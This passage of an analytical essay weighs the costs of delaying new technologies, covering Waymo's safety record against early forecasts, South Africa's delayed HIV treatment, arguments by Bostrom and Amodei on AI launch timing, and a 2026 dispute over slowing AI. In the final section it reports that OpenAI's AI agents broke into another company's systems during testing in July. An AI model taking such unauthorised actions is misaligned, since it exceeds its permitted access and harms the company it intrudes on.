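| The market reaches $42 billion by 2025 | By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles in all, so $42 billion would have meant $155 a mile |
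| Human and automated drivers share the roads "probably for many decades" (Martin) | Human drivers still cover more than 99.9% of miles |

The $42 billion may have included more than taxi rides, but no plausible definition would explain so large a gap. Martin's forecast has held up best. He also expected the cars to reduce crashes and injuries significantly, so his doubts were about timing and how to measure safety.

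Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs more than 4,000 driverless taxis in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Its published mileage, which covers its five main areas, rose from just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) to 271.3 million at the end of June. That is about 51 million miles in three months, or a rate of 204 million a year. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, so Waymo's share is about 0.006 per cent. Other companies publish little or no mileage, but even if together they drove ten times as much as Waymo, driverless cars would account for less than a tenth of one per cent of American driving.

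Waymo's average monthly mileage in the first half of 2026 was about five times its 2024 level, but in the five main areas it drove about as far in the second quarter as in the first. The share would need to grow another 160-fold to reach 1 per cent.

### The crash that stopped Cruise

In 2023 Cruise, owned by General Motors, was a serious rival to Waymo in San Francisco and was expanding its driverless taxi service. Then another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her and probably injured her further. Cruise stopped all driverless operations that October.

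*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes this as one of two crashes that were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. In the other, in 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian.

The backlash against Cruise followed one bad accident, but the company's wider safety record was also poor. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per mile in San Francisco, using about one million driverless miles from Waymo and three-quarters of a million from Cruise. Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers working for Uber, while Cruise's crashed much more often. The samples are small, but they suggest that Cruise had not met even the lower of RAND's two standards. Its failure is evidence against releasing cars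 before anyone has shown that they are safer than people, but Kalra and Groves never recommended doing that.

The crash also did not halt the industry. Teoh and colleagues report crash counts and rates that imply Waymo drove about 9 million driverless miles in 2023 and 40 million in 2024. Waymo had a better record than its competitor and kept growing after that company collapsed, although nobody knows how much faster it would have grown otherwise.

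### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

Most of the evidence on Waymo's safety comes from Waymo. Its researchers calculate a crash rate per driverless mile from the reports that the company must file with federal regulators, then compare it with the rate for human drivers on similar roads, which they take from police records. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. About 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers also raise the human injury rate to account for them.

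Waymo calculates that in 271.3 million miles its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The best independent check is a study by IIHS, a research institute funded by car insurers, published in July 2026 before peer review. Driverless companies had to report even tiny scrapes, so the researchers read hundreds of crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They compared Waymo's 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

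In two studies with Waymo researchers, the reinsurance company Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of police reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early comparison by Waymo's own researchers, covering 7.1 million miles. The result for injuries was much the same as in Waymo's latest figures.

| Study | Driverless miles | Reduction compared with human drivers | Waymo's part |
|---|---|---|---|
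| Waymo's early comparison | 7.1 million | 80% for injury crashes, 55% for crashes police would record | carried out the study |
| First Swiss Re study | 3.8 million | 76% for property claims, no injury claims at all | took part |
| Second Swiss Re study | 25 million | 88% for property claims, 92% for injury claims | took part |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | 68% for crashes people would report, 81% for injury crashes | supplied the mileage |
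| Waymo's figures to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% for injury crashes, 95% for serious ones | carried out the study |

Inflated early estimates usually fall as evidence accumulates, which is the reason for shrinkage. But Waymo's estimate for injury crashes has barely changed while its mileage has grown 38-fold.

The size of the reduction depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS puts it at 1.27. Most of that gap probably comes from Waymo's adjustments for the busy districts where its cars work and for unreported crashes. Both adjustments are reasonable in principle, and both make Waymo look better. A harsh test compares Waymo's own count of injury crashes, including very minor ones, with the lower IIHS rate for human drivers. On that test, Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes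 per million miles across all areas, against 1.49 for human drivers, which is still a reduction of 55 per cent.

Empty cars also make Waymo's injury figures look better, because fewer people can be hurt when a car has nobody in it. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison, 31 involved an empty car. In six of those, someone was hurt or it was unclear whether anyone was, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people on board. If the empty cars had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, Waymo's advantage on injury crashes would fall from 81 per cent to about 74 per cent.

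The average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so beating it is a modest standard. The second Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with human drivers in recent models and still found a 90 per cent reduction in injury claims. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 72 of them someone else ran into the Waymo, and in 48 of those the other vehicle hit it from behind. Waymo's own mistakes were mostly excessive caution. In one case, a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane after a routing error, which led to a crash between two human drivers.

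The results apply to one company in a few cities without much snow. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was only 35 per cent lower than human drivers' in San Francisco, and it was 3 per cent higher in Austin, though Waymo had only two crashes there. The company had still not mastered freeways by 2026. *Data*, a newspaper report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, notes that it suspended freeway trips in May to fix problems around construction sites.

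### Injuries and deaths avoided so far

Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths over the distance its cars have driven without a human driver. Its cars had three, or 55 fewer. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, allowing for chance alone. Waymo's count of three could also rise, because the company leaves a crash out of this category until it has obtained the police report.

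At the present mileage, the reduction amounts to about 41 fewer serious crashes a year. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that it avoided one every eight days, or 46 a year. By the same method, its cars avoid about 630 injury crashes of all kinds a year. For comparison, crashes injured 2.4 million people in the United States in 2015.

RAND set out to count deaths, but there is too little evidence to measure them. The human drivers in the IIHS comparison were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles to the end of 2024 would have produced about one fatal crash. There were none, but a human driver with the same crash rate would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance. Over 271 million miles, that rate would produce about six fatal crashes, and Waymo has been involved in at least one. In September 2025 a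 motorcyclist rode into the back of a Waymo and fell, and a passing car hit and killed him. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a reliable result.

Even if Waymo's cars had avoided every fatal crash that human drivers would have had over the same mileage, they would have prevented only about six such crashes in total. RAND's early-release scenario averages 22,000 lives saved a year over half a century. Comparing Waymo's record with that average is a little unfair, because the scenario also starts slowly. But if driverless cars had reached 1 per cent of American miles by 2026 and were 50 per cent safer than human drivers, they would be preventing about 185 deaths a year. That is still far more than Waymo can have prevented, although its cars are probably much safer than the ones in this example.

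The sceptics of 2017 were therefore right about timing and scale, and the reach of driverless cars has so far fallen short of what advocates promised. But the cars are safer than the advocates' case required. RAND's argument for early release needed a car only 10 per cent safer than a human driver, and Waymo's appears to be at least 55 per cent safer on injuries, even under the harsh test.

### Whether faster release would have helped

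Kalra and Groves expected that driverless cars would need wide use to improve, because driving software learns from the miles it covers. Groves said that nearly perfect cars might be "extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment". So far, events have not supported this part of the argument. Waymo reached an 80 per cent reduction in injury crashes within its first 7.1 million driverless miles, a tiny share of national driving. Regulators never really had to choose between saving many lives with a mediocre car and saving fewer by waiting for an excellent one.

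They would also have struggled to apply the 10 per cent standard. Based on the human rate in the IIHS study, a company whose cars were 10 per cent less likely to be in a fatal crash would need about 16 billion miles of driving to show that the difference was not due to chance. At Waymo's present annual mileage, that would take almost 80 years. Injury crashes are much more common, but showing a 10 per cent reduction in them would still take more than 230 million miles, a total Waymo passed only in 2026. Larger improvements can be shown with far fewer miles. A regulator who insists on evidence before wide release will therefore in effect require cars to be much safer than human drivers, whether or not the law does.

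A looser standard in 2017 probably wouldn't have brought driverless cars into use much sooner. Companies then had only small fleets with trained drivers ready to take over, and permission to sell a driverless car has no effect until someone can build one. A looser standard might have mattered more around 2022, when Waymo had a good car but few places to run it. Reaching the present level of service two years earlier would have prevented 80 or 90 more serious crashes. It would have prevented many more if it had also brought forward a future in which these cars do most of the driving. In RAND's scenarios, each year of delay leads to 26,000 more deaths only because the cars eventually drive 80 per cent of miles.

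The risk of a backlash also depends on how safe the cars are. If cars 10 per cent safer than human drivers covered a tenth of American miles, they would save about 370 lives a year and be involved in some 3,300 deaths, or nine a day. Nobody has tested whether the public would accept that. Kalra and Groves thought people might be less tolerant of mistakes by machines, and the reaction to Waymo suggests they were right. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes protests in San Francisco after the company's cars killed animals, and a city supervisor's call to let residents vote on whether driverless cars may operate in their communities.

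A good safety record seems to give some protection. In July 2026, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association said in a statement that people should judge the cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive. An official from the same group had earlier called RAND's analysis speculative. The data existed because Waymo had driven those miles, and Waymo had been able to keep driving because its cars rarely hurt anyone. If companies had put millions of slightly safer cars on the road in 2020, they would have had better evidence sooner, but also thousands of deaths to explain while they collected it.

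## HIV medicines and the delay before a treatment reaches patients

Factories could cheaply make effective drugs to control HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, but for years most people in poor countries who needed them couldn't get them. The drugs were rare there for different reasons than driverless taxis, which are rare because companies have built few of them.

### A treatment that worked at once

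From late 1996, doctors in rich countries could prescribe combination antiretroviral therapy, usually three drugs taken together to stop HIV from multiplying. About 50,000 Americans died of AIDS in 1995. By 1998 the annual toll had fallen to 17,047, according to *New data show continued decline in AIDS deaths* (1999), a press release from the CDC, the US public health agency. The benefit lasted in a group of Italian patients, whose rate of AIDS-related deaths fell from 1.45 per 100 people a year in 1997–98 to 0.10 in 2020–22, according to *All-cause and Cause-specific Mortality in People With HIV in Italy in 1997–2022*.

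Even in the United States, some people gained much more than others. Between 1996 and 1997, AIDS deaths fell by 51 per cent among white Americans and by 35 per cent among African Americans. The decline then slowed for everyone. The CDC thought this was partly because the drugs had already reached most people who knew they had HIV and could benefit from treatment. Others with HIV included people who had never taken an HIV test, people who struggled to keep taking the pills and people whose virus had become resistant.

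### From $10,000 a year to under $100

The therapy cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient a year. Drug companies charged similar prices around the world because they feared that cheap sales in poor countries would undercut their prices in rich ones. As a result, relative to income per person, the drugs cost more in South Africa in 1998 than in Sweden or the United States, according to *Access to Drugs for Treatment of Noncommunicable Diseases*. *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* describes how UN agencies, academics and major donors argued against paying for treatment there and wanted the money to go to prevention instead.

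Patients' groups campaigned against these prices, and in May 2000 five drug companies offered discounts to developing countries. Indian manufacturers could charge much less because India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005, so they could copy the drugs and compete with one another, as *Driving a decade of change* explains. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered the three-drug combination for $350 a year, according to *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs*. By 2007 the median price of the standard combination in developing countries was below $100.

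Treatment spread much more slowly than prices fell. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* cites a World Health Organization estimate from the early 2000s that six million people could benefit from the drugs immediately and only 300,000, or one in twenty, were getting them. The large programmes came later. In 2003 the United States launched PEPFAR, its emergency plan for AIDS relief. PEPFAR had spent $120 billion by August 2024, and the US government credits it with saving more than 25 million lives. In December 2003 the World Health Organization set a goal of treating three million people by the end of 2005.

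By 2005, nine years after the therapy became available in rich countries, it was reaching 85 per cent of the people who needed it in Botswana, 71 per cent in Namibia and 23 per cent in South Africa. These neighbouring countries had similar resources per person and similarly severe epidemics, so neither the science nor the price explains the difference.

### What South Africa's delay cost

In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, declared the antiretroviral drug AZT toxic and questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. His government went on to restrict the use of a donated drug, nevirapine, and to obstruct grants from the Global Fund, an international fund for fighting AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, calculated the consequences. For each year from 2000 to 2005, they estimated

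life-years lost = AIDS deaths × (feasible coverage − actual coverage) × 6.7

Coverage is the share of people needing treatment who receive it, and 6.7 is the average number of years of life that treatment adds for someone who starts it late. Feasible coverage is the researchers' judgement of the coverage the country could have reached as prices fell and foreign money became available.

| Year | AIDS deaths | Actual coverage | Feasible coverage | Deaths due to the gap |
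|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | under 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | under 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | under 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | under 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |

The deaths add up to 334,300, and the lost years to 2.2 million.

Chigwedere and colleagues made a similar calculation for babies. About 60,000 babies a year caught HIV from their mothers, and a dose of nevirapine for mother and child cut the risk of transmission by 47 per cent. A feasible programme would have prevented about 35,000 infections over the six years. Each infection shortened a child's life by about 45 years, so these infections add another 1.6 million lost years, although there were far fewer babies than adults.

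The result depends mostly on how much coverage was feasible. If South Africa could have reached only 40 per cent by 2005, the estimate of adult deaths falls to 226,800. If it could have matched Namibia's coverage of about 70 per cent, the estimate rises to 503,300. Botswana and Namibia had far fewer patients to treat, so assuming lower coverage for South Africa seems right. The researcher Nattrass made a separate estimate using the Western Cape, a South African province that had defied national policy. If the whole country had provided the drugs at the Western Cape's rate, it could have prevented about 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007, according to AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths*. The two estimates cover different periods, so their close match is partly luck, but both put avoidable deaths in the hundreds of thousands.

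### Years lost before the discovery and after it

The usual estimate of the harm from delay counts people who die before a technology exists. These people made up most of the avoidable HIV deaths in the United States. If the therapy had arrived a year earlier and American deaths had followed the same path one year ahead, each year from 1995 to 1997 would have had the next year's death toll. The total for those three years would have been lower by the difference between the 1995 and 1998 tolls, or about 33,000 deaths.

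Between 2000 and 2005, when the therapy already existed, 1.76 million people died of AIDS in South Africa. If the discovery and South Africa's actual roll-out had both come a year earlier, the coverage figures in the table imply about 62,000 fewer deaths from 2000 to 2004. If the discovery had come earlier but the government had still started treatment when it did, the earlier discovery would have prevented no deaths in those years. The feasible programme would have prevented about 248,000 deaths over the same five years with no change in the date of discovery.

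Better policy would have prevented only some of the deaths. Chigwedere and colleagues attribute 334,300 of them, or 19 per cent of the total, to the government. Even a willing government would have needed time to find money, train staff and identify patients, and an AI-designed cure would probably face similar delays.

### Whether the worst-off should want an early launch

Bostrom argues that old, sick or poor people should want superintelligence sooner than healthy, comfortable people should, because they have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. The old and sick may also die before the odds of a good outcome improve. He concludes that a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, should want an earlier launch than someone who gives everyone's benefits equal weight.

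Bostrom considers the objection that people in poor countries can afford to wait because they are younger on average. He replies that their shorter life expectancy outweighs their youth, so they have fewer years left on average. He also considers the view that a life is like a cup that is full after about 70 years. This view would favour a much later launch, because the young could lose their normal span while the old would have little to gain. He rejects it, since he thinks long lives seem unappealing mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. That reply works for people the new medicine restores to health, but anyone who doesn't receive it would still grow old in the usual way.

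Bostrom notes that citizens of the country that leads AI development might benefit more than others, but says such questions "fall outside the scope of this paper". They matter a great deal to his argument about the poor. In the opening section's example, waiting a year reduces extinction risk by two percentage points, and speed is better only if at least 16 per cent of the promised benefit materialises. Suppose that a fifth of the world's people receive 90 per cent of the promised thousand years on average and everyone else receives 10 per cent.

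| Group | Share of the promise received | Gain from waiting a year (life-years per person) | Cost of waiting a year (life-years per person) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person in five | 90% | 18.8 | 22.5 | speed |
| Four people in five | 10% | 2.8 | 2.5 | delay |
| Average | 26% | 6.0 | 6.5 | speed |

Speed gives the larger total number of years but makes four people in five worse off. The first group gains 3.7 years per person, which outweighs the loss of 0.3 years per person in the second group. A prioritarian who gave the second group slightly more than three times the weight of the first would choose delay. In this example, concern for the worst-off is a reason to wait, the opposite of Bostrom's conclusion.

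His argument is much stronger for the sick than for the poor. Someone with 20 years left instead of 40 has half as many ordinary years to lose in a catastrophe and is twice as likely to die during the year of waiting. By the same formula, that person should favour speed if they can expect as little as 1.3 per cent of the promised benefit. For a person close to death, almost any chance of a cure is worth the risk, because they have so few years to lose.

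Poor people who are healthy are in between. If the four people in five have 35 years left instead of 40, they break even at 8 per cent of the promised benefits. They would narrowly favour speed if they received 10 per cent, and delay if they received 5 per cent. Whether the poor should want an early launch therefore depends on whether their shorter lives outweigh their smaller share of the benefits, and Bostrom examines only the shorter lives.

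### Amodei on poor countries and concentrated wealth

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei notes that income per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He writes that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the United States and did little for sub-Saharan Africa. He is less confident that AI can fix inequality than that it can invent medicines, because intelligence can't as easily overcome corruption and weak institutions. Still, he guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI.

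HIV treatment spread that fast in Botswana and Namibia but not in South Africa, where it had reached less than 3 per cent after five years and 23 per cent after nine. None of the three is among the world's poorest countries. Amodei has grounds for expecting future treatments to do better. He points out that central campaigns eradicated smallpox, and that a vaccine people need only once is much easier to deliver than a treatment they need after every infection. HIV treatment is one of the harder ones to distribute because patients have to take pills for life.

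But in South Africa, being easy to deliver wasn't enough to get nevirapine to patients. The drug needed only a single dose for mother and baby, its maker had offered it free for five years, and 84 per cent of pregnant women already saw a trained health worker. Yet before 2003 it reached less than 3 per cent of the women who needed it. Better logistics, with or without AI, do little good when a government doesn't want the medicine.

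If Amodei is right that half the benefits would reach poor countries, and the other promises hold, people there would receive 50 per cent of the promised benefits, well above the 16 per cent break-even point. But if the cures also had only an even chance of being feasible and, if feasible, delivered half of what their advocates claimed, the expected share would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, and delay would be narrowly better for anyone with an average life expectancy.

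Amodei expects less inequality of access within rich countries, because markets there usually make valuable technologies cheaper and voters can demand that everyone gets them. The American record on HIV partly supports this. HIV drugs quickly cut deaths among both black and white Americans, but in 1998 the death rate among black Americans was still nearly ten times the rate among white Americans.

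Income may be harder to share than medicine. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei fears that AI could displace workers across many jobs at once and cause an unprecedented concentration of wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 per cent of American GDP, or roughly $600 billion today, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion when Amodei was writing. Amodei thinks AI could produce personal fortunes in the trillions. He also warns of "geographic inequality", with a growing share of the world's wealth in Silicon Valley.

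AI could even lower incomes in poor countries. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz argue that AI threatens to reverse the gains that developing countries have made from world trade over the past half-century. AI tends to reduce the need for labour and raw materials, which many of these countries sell, and it favours a few winners, mostly in rich countries. Their argument is theoretical. The workplace studies that Gans cites are more encouraging about inequality within firms, since less skilled workers gained most. But those workers kept their jobs, and Amodei is concerned about people who lose theirs. If Korinek and Stiglitz are right, faster AI would lower incomes in some countries even if it never caused a catastrophe, and only better health could make up for that.

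### If prices fall with time

Supporters of developing AI quickly can reply that new treatments usually start out expensive and become cheap, as HIV drugs did. According to *Decisions of persons, the pharmaceutical industry, and donors in disease contraction*, the price of the standard combination fell about a hundredfold between 2000 and 2007, and a later agreement cut the price of a single daily pill to about $75 a year.

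This reply is strong in the worked example. Suppose the poorly served group receives 10 per cent of the promised benefits at first and more when prices drop ten years later. About 78 per cent of its members would still be alive by then, so speed is better if their eventual share reaches just 18 per cent. If prices fell only after 20 years, about the length of a drug patent, an eventual share of 20 per cent would be enough. People who give less weight to later benefits would need a larger share. For everyone else, cheaper treatment restores the case for speed if it comes within their lifetimes, even if it is far from universal.

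Time alone did not make HIV drugs cheap, though. Between May 2001 and May 2002, the average price of one common combination fell from $12,569 a year to $1,484 in Haiti, but only from $6,251 to $5,583 in El Salvador and from $3,914 to $3,820 in Mexico. Patients who needed a different combination, often because their virus had become resistant, benefited much less. In 2008 middle-income countries paid $3,306 per patient a year for those drugs and $91 for the standard ones. Prices fell furthest where several manufacturers were allowed to compete, and Indian manufacturers have had much less freedom to copy new medicines since India changed its patent law in 2005. An AI-designed therapy that one company controls might stay expensive for much longer.

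### If an earlier discovery also starts the roll-out earlier

A second reply is that because treatments take years to spread, there is all the more reason to invent them soon. If a treatment takes ten years to get from the laboratory to the clinic whenever it is invented, inventing it a year earlier gets it to everyone a year earlier, including the people who receive it last.

The reply is sound when the lag is fixed, as it would be if factories and clinics needed a certain number of years to expand. It fails when the roll-out depends on something unrelated to the discovery, such as a change of government. Most cases are mixed. The campaigns for cheaper HIV drugs could begin only once the drugs existed, while South Africa's refusal to supply them followed from its leaders' views. Sometimes an early discovery has another advantage. Indian companies were free to copy the first HIV combinations,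 but might have had to wait for patents to expire if the same drugs had appeared after 2005.

In the example, even if everyone eventually receives all the promised benefits, launching a year earlier loses 20.8 life-years per person through added risk and gains 25 if the cures arrive a full year earlier. The earlier launch is worthwhile only if it brings the cures forward by at least ten months. If it brings them forward by only six, it gains 12.5 life-years, and waiting is better. Someone who thinks politics will decide when the treatments reach most people should therefore put much less weight on the date of the discovery.

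### If governments can share the benefits separately

The most direct reply is that distribution is a separate problem. If speed produces a larger total benefit, governments can go fast and then share the gains. In the example, the well-served group's share would have to fall from 90 to 66 per cent to raise everyone else's from 10 to 16 per cent, the point at which they break even, and the well-served group would still favour speed. In practice, it should have to give up less than that, because once factories can make more pills, supplying one person doesn't require taking them from another.

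Brazil showed that a country could get HIV treatment to patients quickly. *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil* (Nunn, Fonseca and colleagues, 2007) describes a programme that guarantees free treatment to everyone with HIV who needs it. Brazil made its own copies of drugs that had no patent there and bargained over the price of the rest. When talks with the owner of one patented drug failed in 2007, the government licensed a generic version without the owner's consent, saving about $30 million a year. In the city of São Paulo, the AIDS death rate began to fall in 1996, as soon as combination therapy arrived, according to *Causes of Death among People Living with AIDS*.

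In poorer countries, treatment came late even though it was a good investment. *Economic Returns to Investment in AIDS Treatment* estimates that treatment programmes there produced economic benefits worth 240 per cent of their cost, with a range from 81 to 287 per cent under different assumptions. Yet PEPFAR began only in 2003, seven years after the therapy became available in rich countries, and many of the patients who needed it in 1996 must have died before then.

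Redistribution therefore restores everyone's case for speed only if people can rely on it before the AI is launched. A promise to share later is weaker, because people who already have the cures risk nothing more by breaking it. Amodei favours progressive taxation, and he and his Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. But he also worries that extreme fortunes could let a small group control government policy, while ordinary people lose the influence they have from being needed as workers. If that happened, the richest people would also be the most able to refuse to share. Governments could reduce this danger by securing the right to manufacture new treatments, and the money to distribute them, while AI developers still need government permission to launch.

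## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI and the evidence each side was asked for

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for their own industry to slow down, which began a public dispute over how fast AI should be developed. Opponents argued that people would lose benefits if development slowed. Each side made very large claims and asked the other for evidence, though it often lacked evidence for its own claims.

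### What people said a slowdown would gain or cost

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for patience in *The Atlantic* on 21 June. She expected AI to help medical research, but not at the pace it had reached in chess or coding. Cancer researchers depend on clinical trials, have limited biological data and can't ethically experiment on people at will. She would accept a longer wait for medical gains if slower deployment gave society more time to deal with job losses, inequality, surveillance and warfare.

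Pierson doubts only the benefits, and the average cancer drug spends almost 11 years in trials, which supports her doubt. Some drug company CEOs are blunter. In Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It*, Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals says that about 50 AI companies searched his company's data on 10,000 compounds and none produced a working drug. Much stronger systems than those companies had might do better. Pierson is willing to wait, but she can't speak for everyone, least of all for a patient whom an earlier cure might save.

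In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) also argued for improving models more slowly, but he did not doubt the benefits. He still expected that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His two reasons for slowing were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's systems. He wrote that an "extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Bostrom gives a similar reason for pausing late.

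"Greatly" is too vague to weigh against the years of life lost to a delay, but the formula in the opening section gives the reduction in risk needed to justify one. At the actual death rate of about 0.8 per cent a year, and with a promise of a thousand more years of life, a year's delay loses about 8 life-years per person. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by at least 0.8 percentage points, or 0.6 points if only a tenth of the promise comes true. Amodei's case for pacing therefore hardly depends on whether he is right about the cures.

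Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends much more on how large the risk is. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent, the delay has to remove only about a thirteenth of the risk to be worthwhile, but if it is 1 per cent, the delay has to remove more than half.

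Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies made an agreement to slow down that breaks antitrust law and makes paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs' evidence includes public statements by the companies' leaders on 12 September and a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They don't object to any company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer fears that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety.

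The loss of product improvements adds little to the general case for speed, because the loss is small for each subscriber. Suppose someone pays $20 a month, and slower improvement takes away a tenth of the value of a year's subscription, or $24. If a life is worth $10 million, the figure Jones used, cutting that person's risk of death by 2.4 in a million would make up for the loss. This doesn't settle the legal claim, because American courts judge such agreements by their effect on competition, not by whether they make the public safer.

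Smaller AI companies were more worried about competition. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the leaders. He expects an industry-wide freeze to hand the market to whoever has the strongest model today. Such a freeze would preserve the six-month gap, but a limit on only the most advanced models would give his institute time to close it.

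Others rejected pacing altogether. TIME published Kumar's *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026) on 28 September. President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax" and said that whoever wins with AI wins. He has in mind an American lead over China, which shouldn't be counted among the benefits to humanity as a whole, because one country's lead is the other's loss. A cancer drug should be counted, since even one from a Chinese laboratory could save American lives.

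Some business people thought that a slowdown would barely harm their companies. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the most advanced models. The article also cites Ramp's AI Index, which found that the top 1 per cent of businesses provide the vast majority of AI companies' revenue from business customers. If most firms have barely begun to use existing models, they can keep gaining from them during a pause. But the same figure suggests that a few heavy users, who may well need the newest models, would bear most of the loss. Some firms may also be holding back because current models aren't good enough for their work. None of this evidence bears much on medicine, where the largest promises depend on systems that don't exist yet.

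To avoid most of the drawbacks of a slowdown, Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) proposes letting research continue at full speed but testing each model thoroughly before release, as regulators do with new drugs. This would protect customers from a faulty product, but it wouldn't have prevented the July break-in, which happened while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model.

### What the companies had done by December

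On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay. He proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic would wait 14 days, as an experiment, and had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated how much each measure would slow AI down. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgements Gan used in his model. The table lists each estimate with the amount of extinction risk the delay would have to remove to be worthwhile. The calculation uses the same formula as before, takes the promised benefits at face value, and assumes that cures would be delayed by as much as the capabilities Lifland considers.

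| Measure | Delay | Extinction risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | about 0.005 percentage points |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continues throughout | about 4 weeks | 0.06 points |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.2 to 0.3 points |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1 to 2 years | 0.8 to 1.5 points |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The first is for the arrival of dangerous capabilities, and the next two are for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Even so, they suggest that Anthropic's own measures amount to a delay of about a month, much less than the freeze whose losses critics described.

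A delay that short can't do much for safety either. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. A 14-day delay for each generation would add up to 84 days. After the first essay, he had compared Amodei to someone driving through fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, and after the second he changed the 50 to 85.

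Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", and gave its great benefits as one of his reasons. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts AI's potential without arguing for it. That is a little harsh, since Amodei argued for it at length in 2024, but the trial results since then haven't made the five-to-ten-year timetable more likely.

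### Who made the estimates and what they gain

Five questions apply equally to claims about AI's benefits and claims about its dangers: who made the estimate and what they gain from it, whether comparable cases exist, whether anyone has tested the claim, whether it could be proved wrong by a certain date, and who has the burden of proof.

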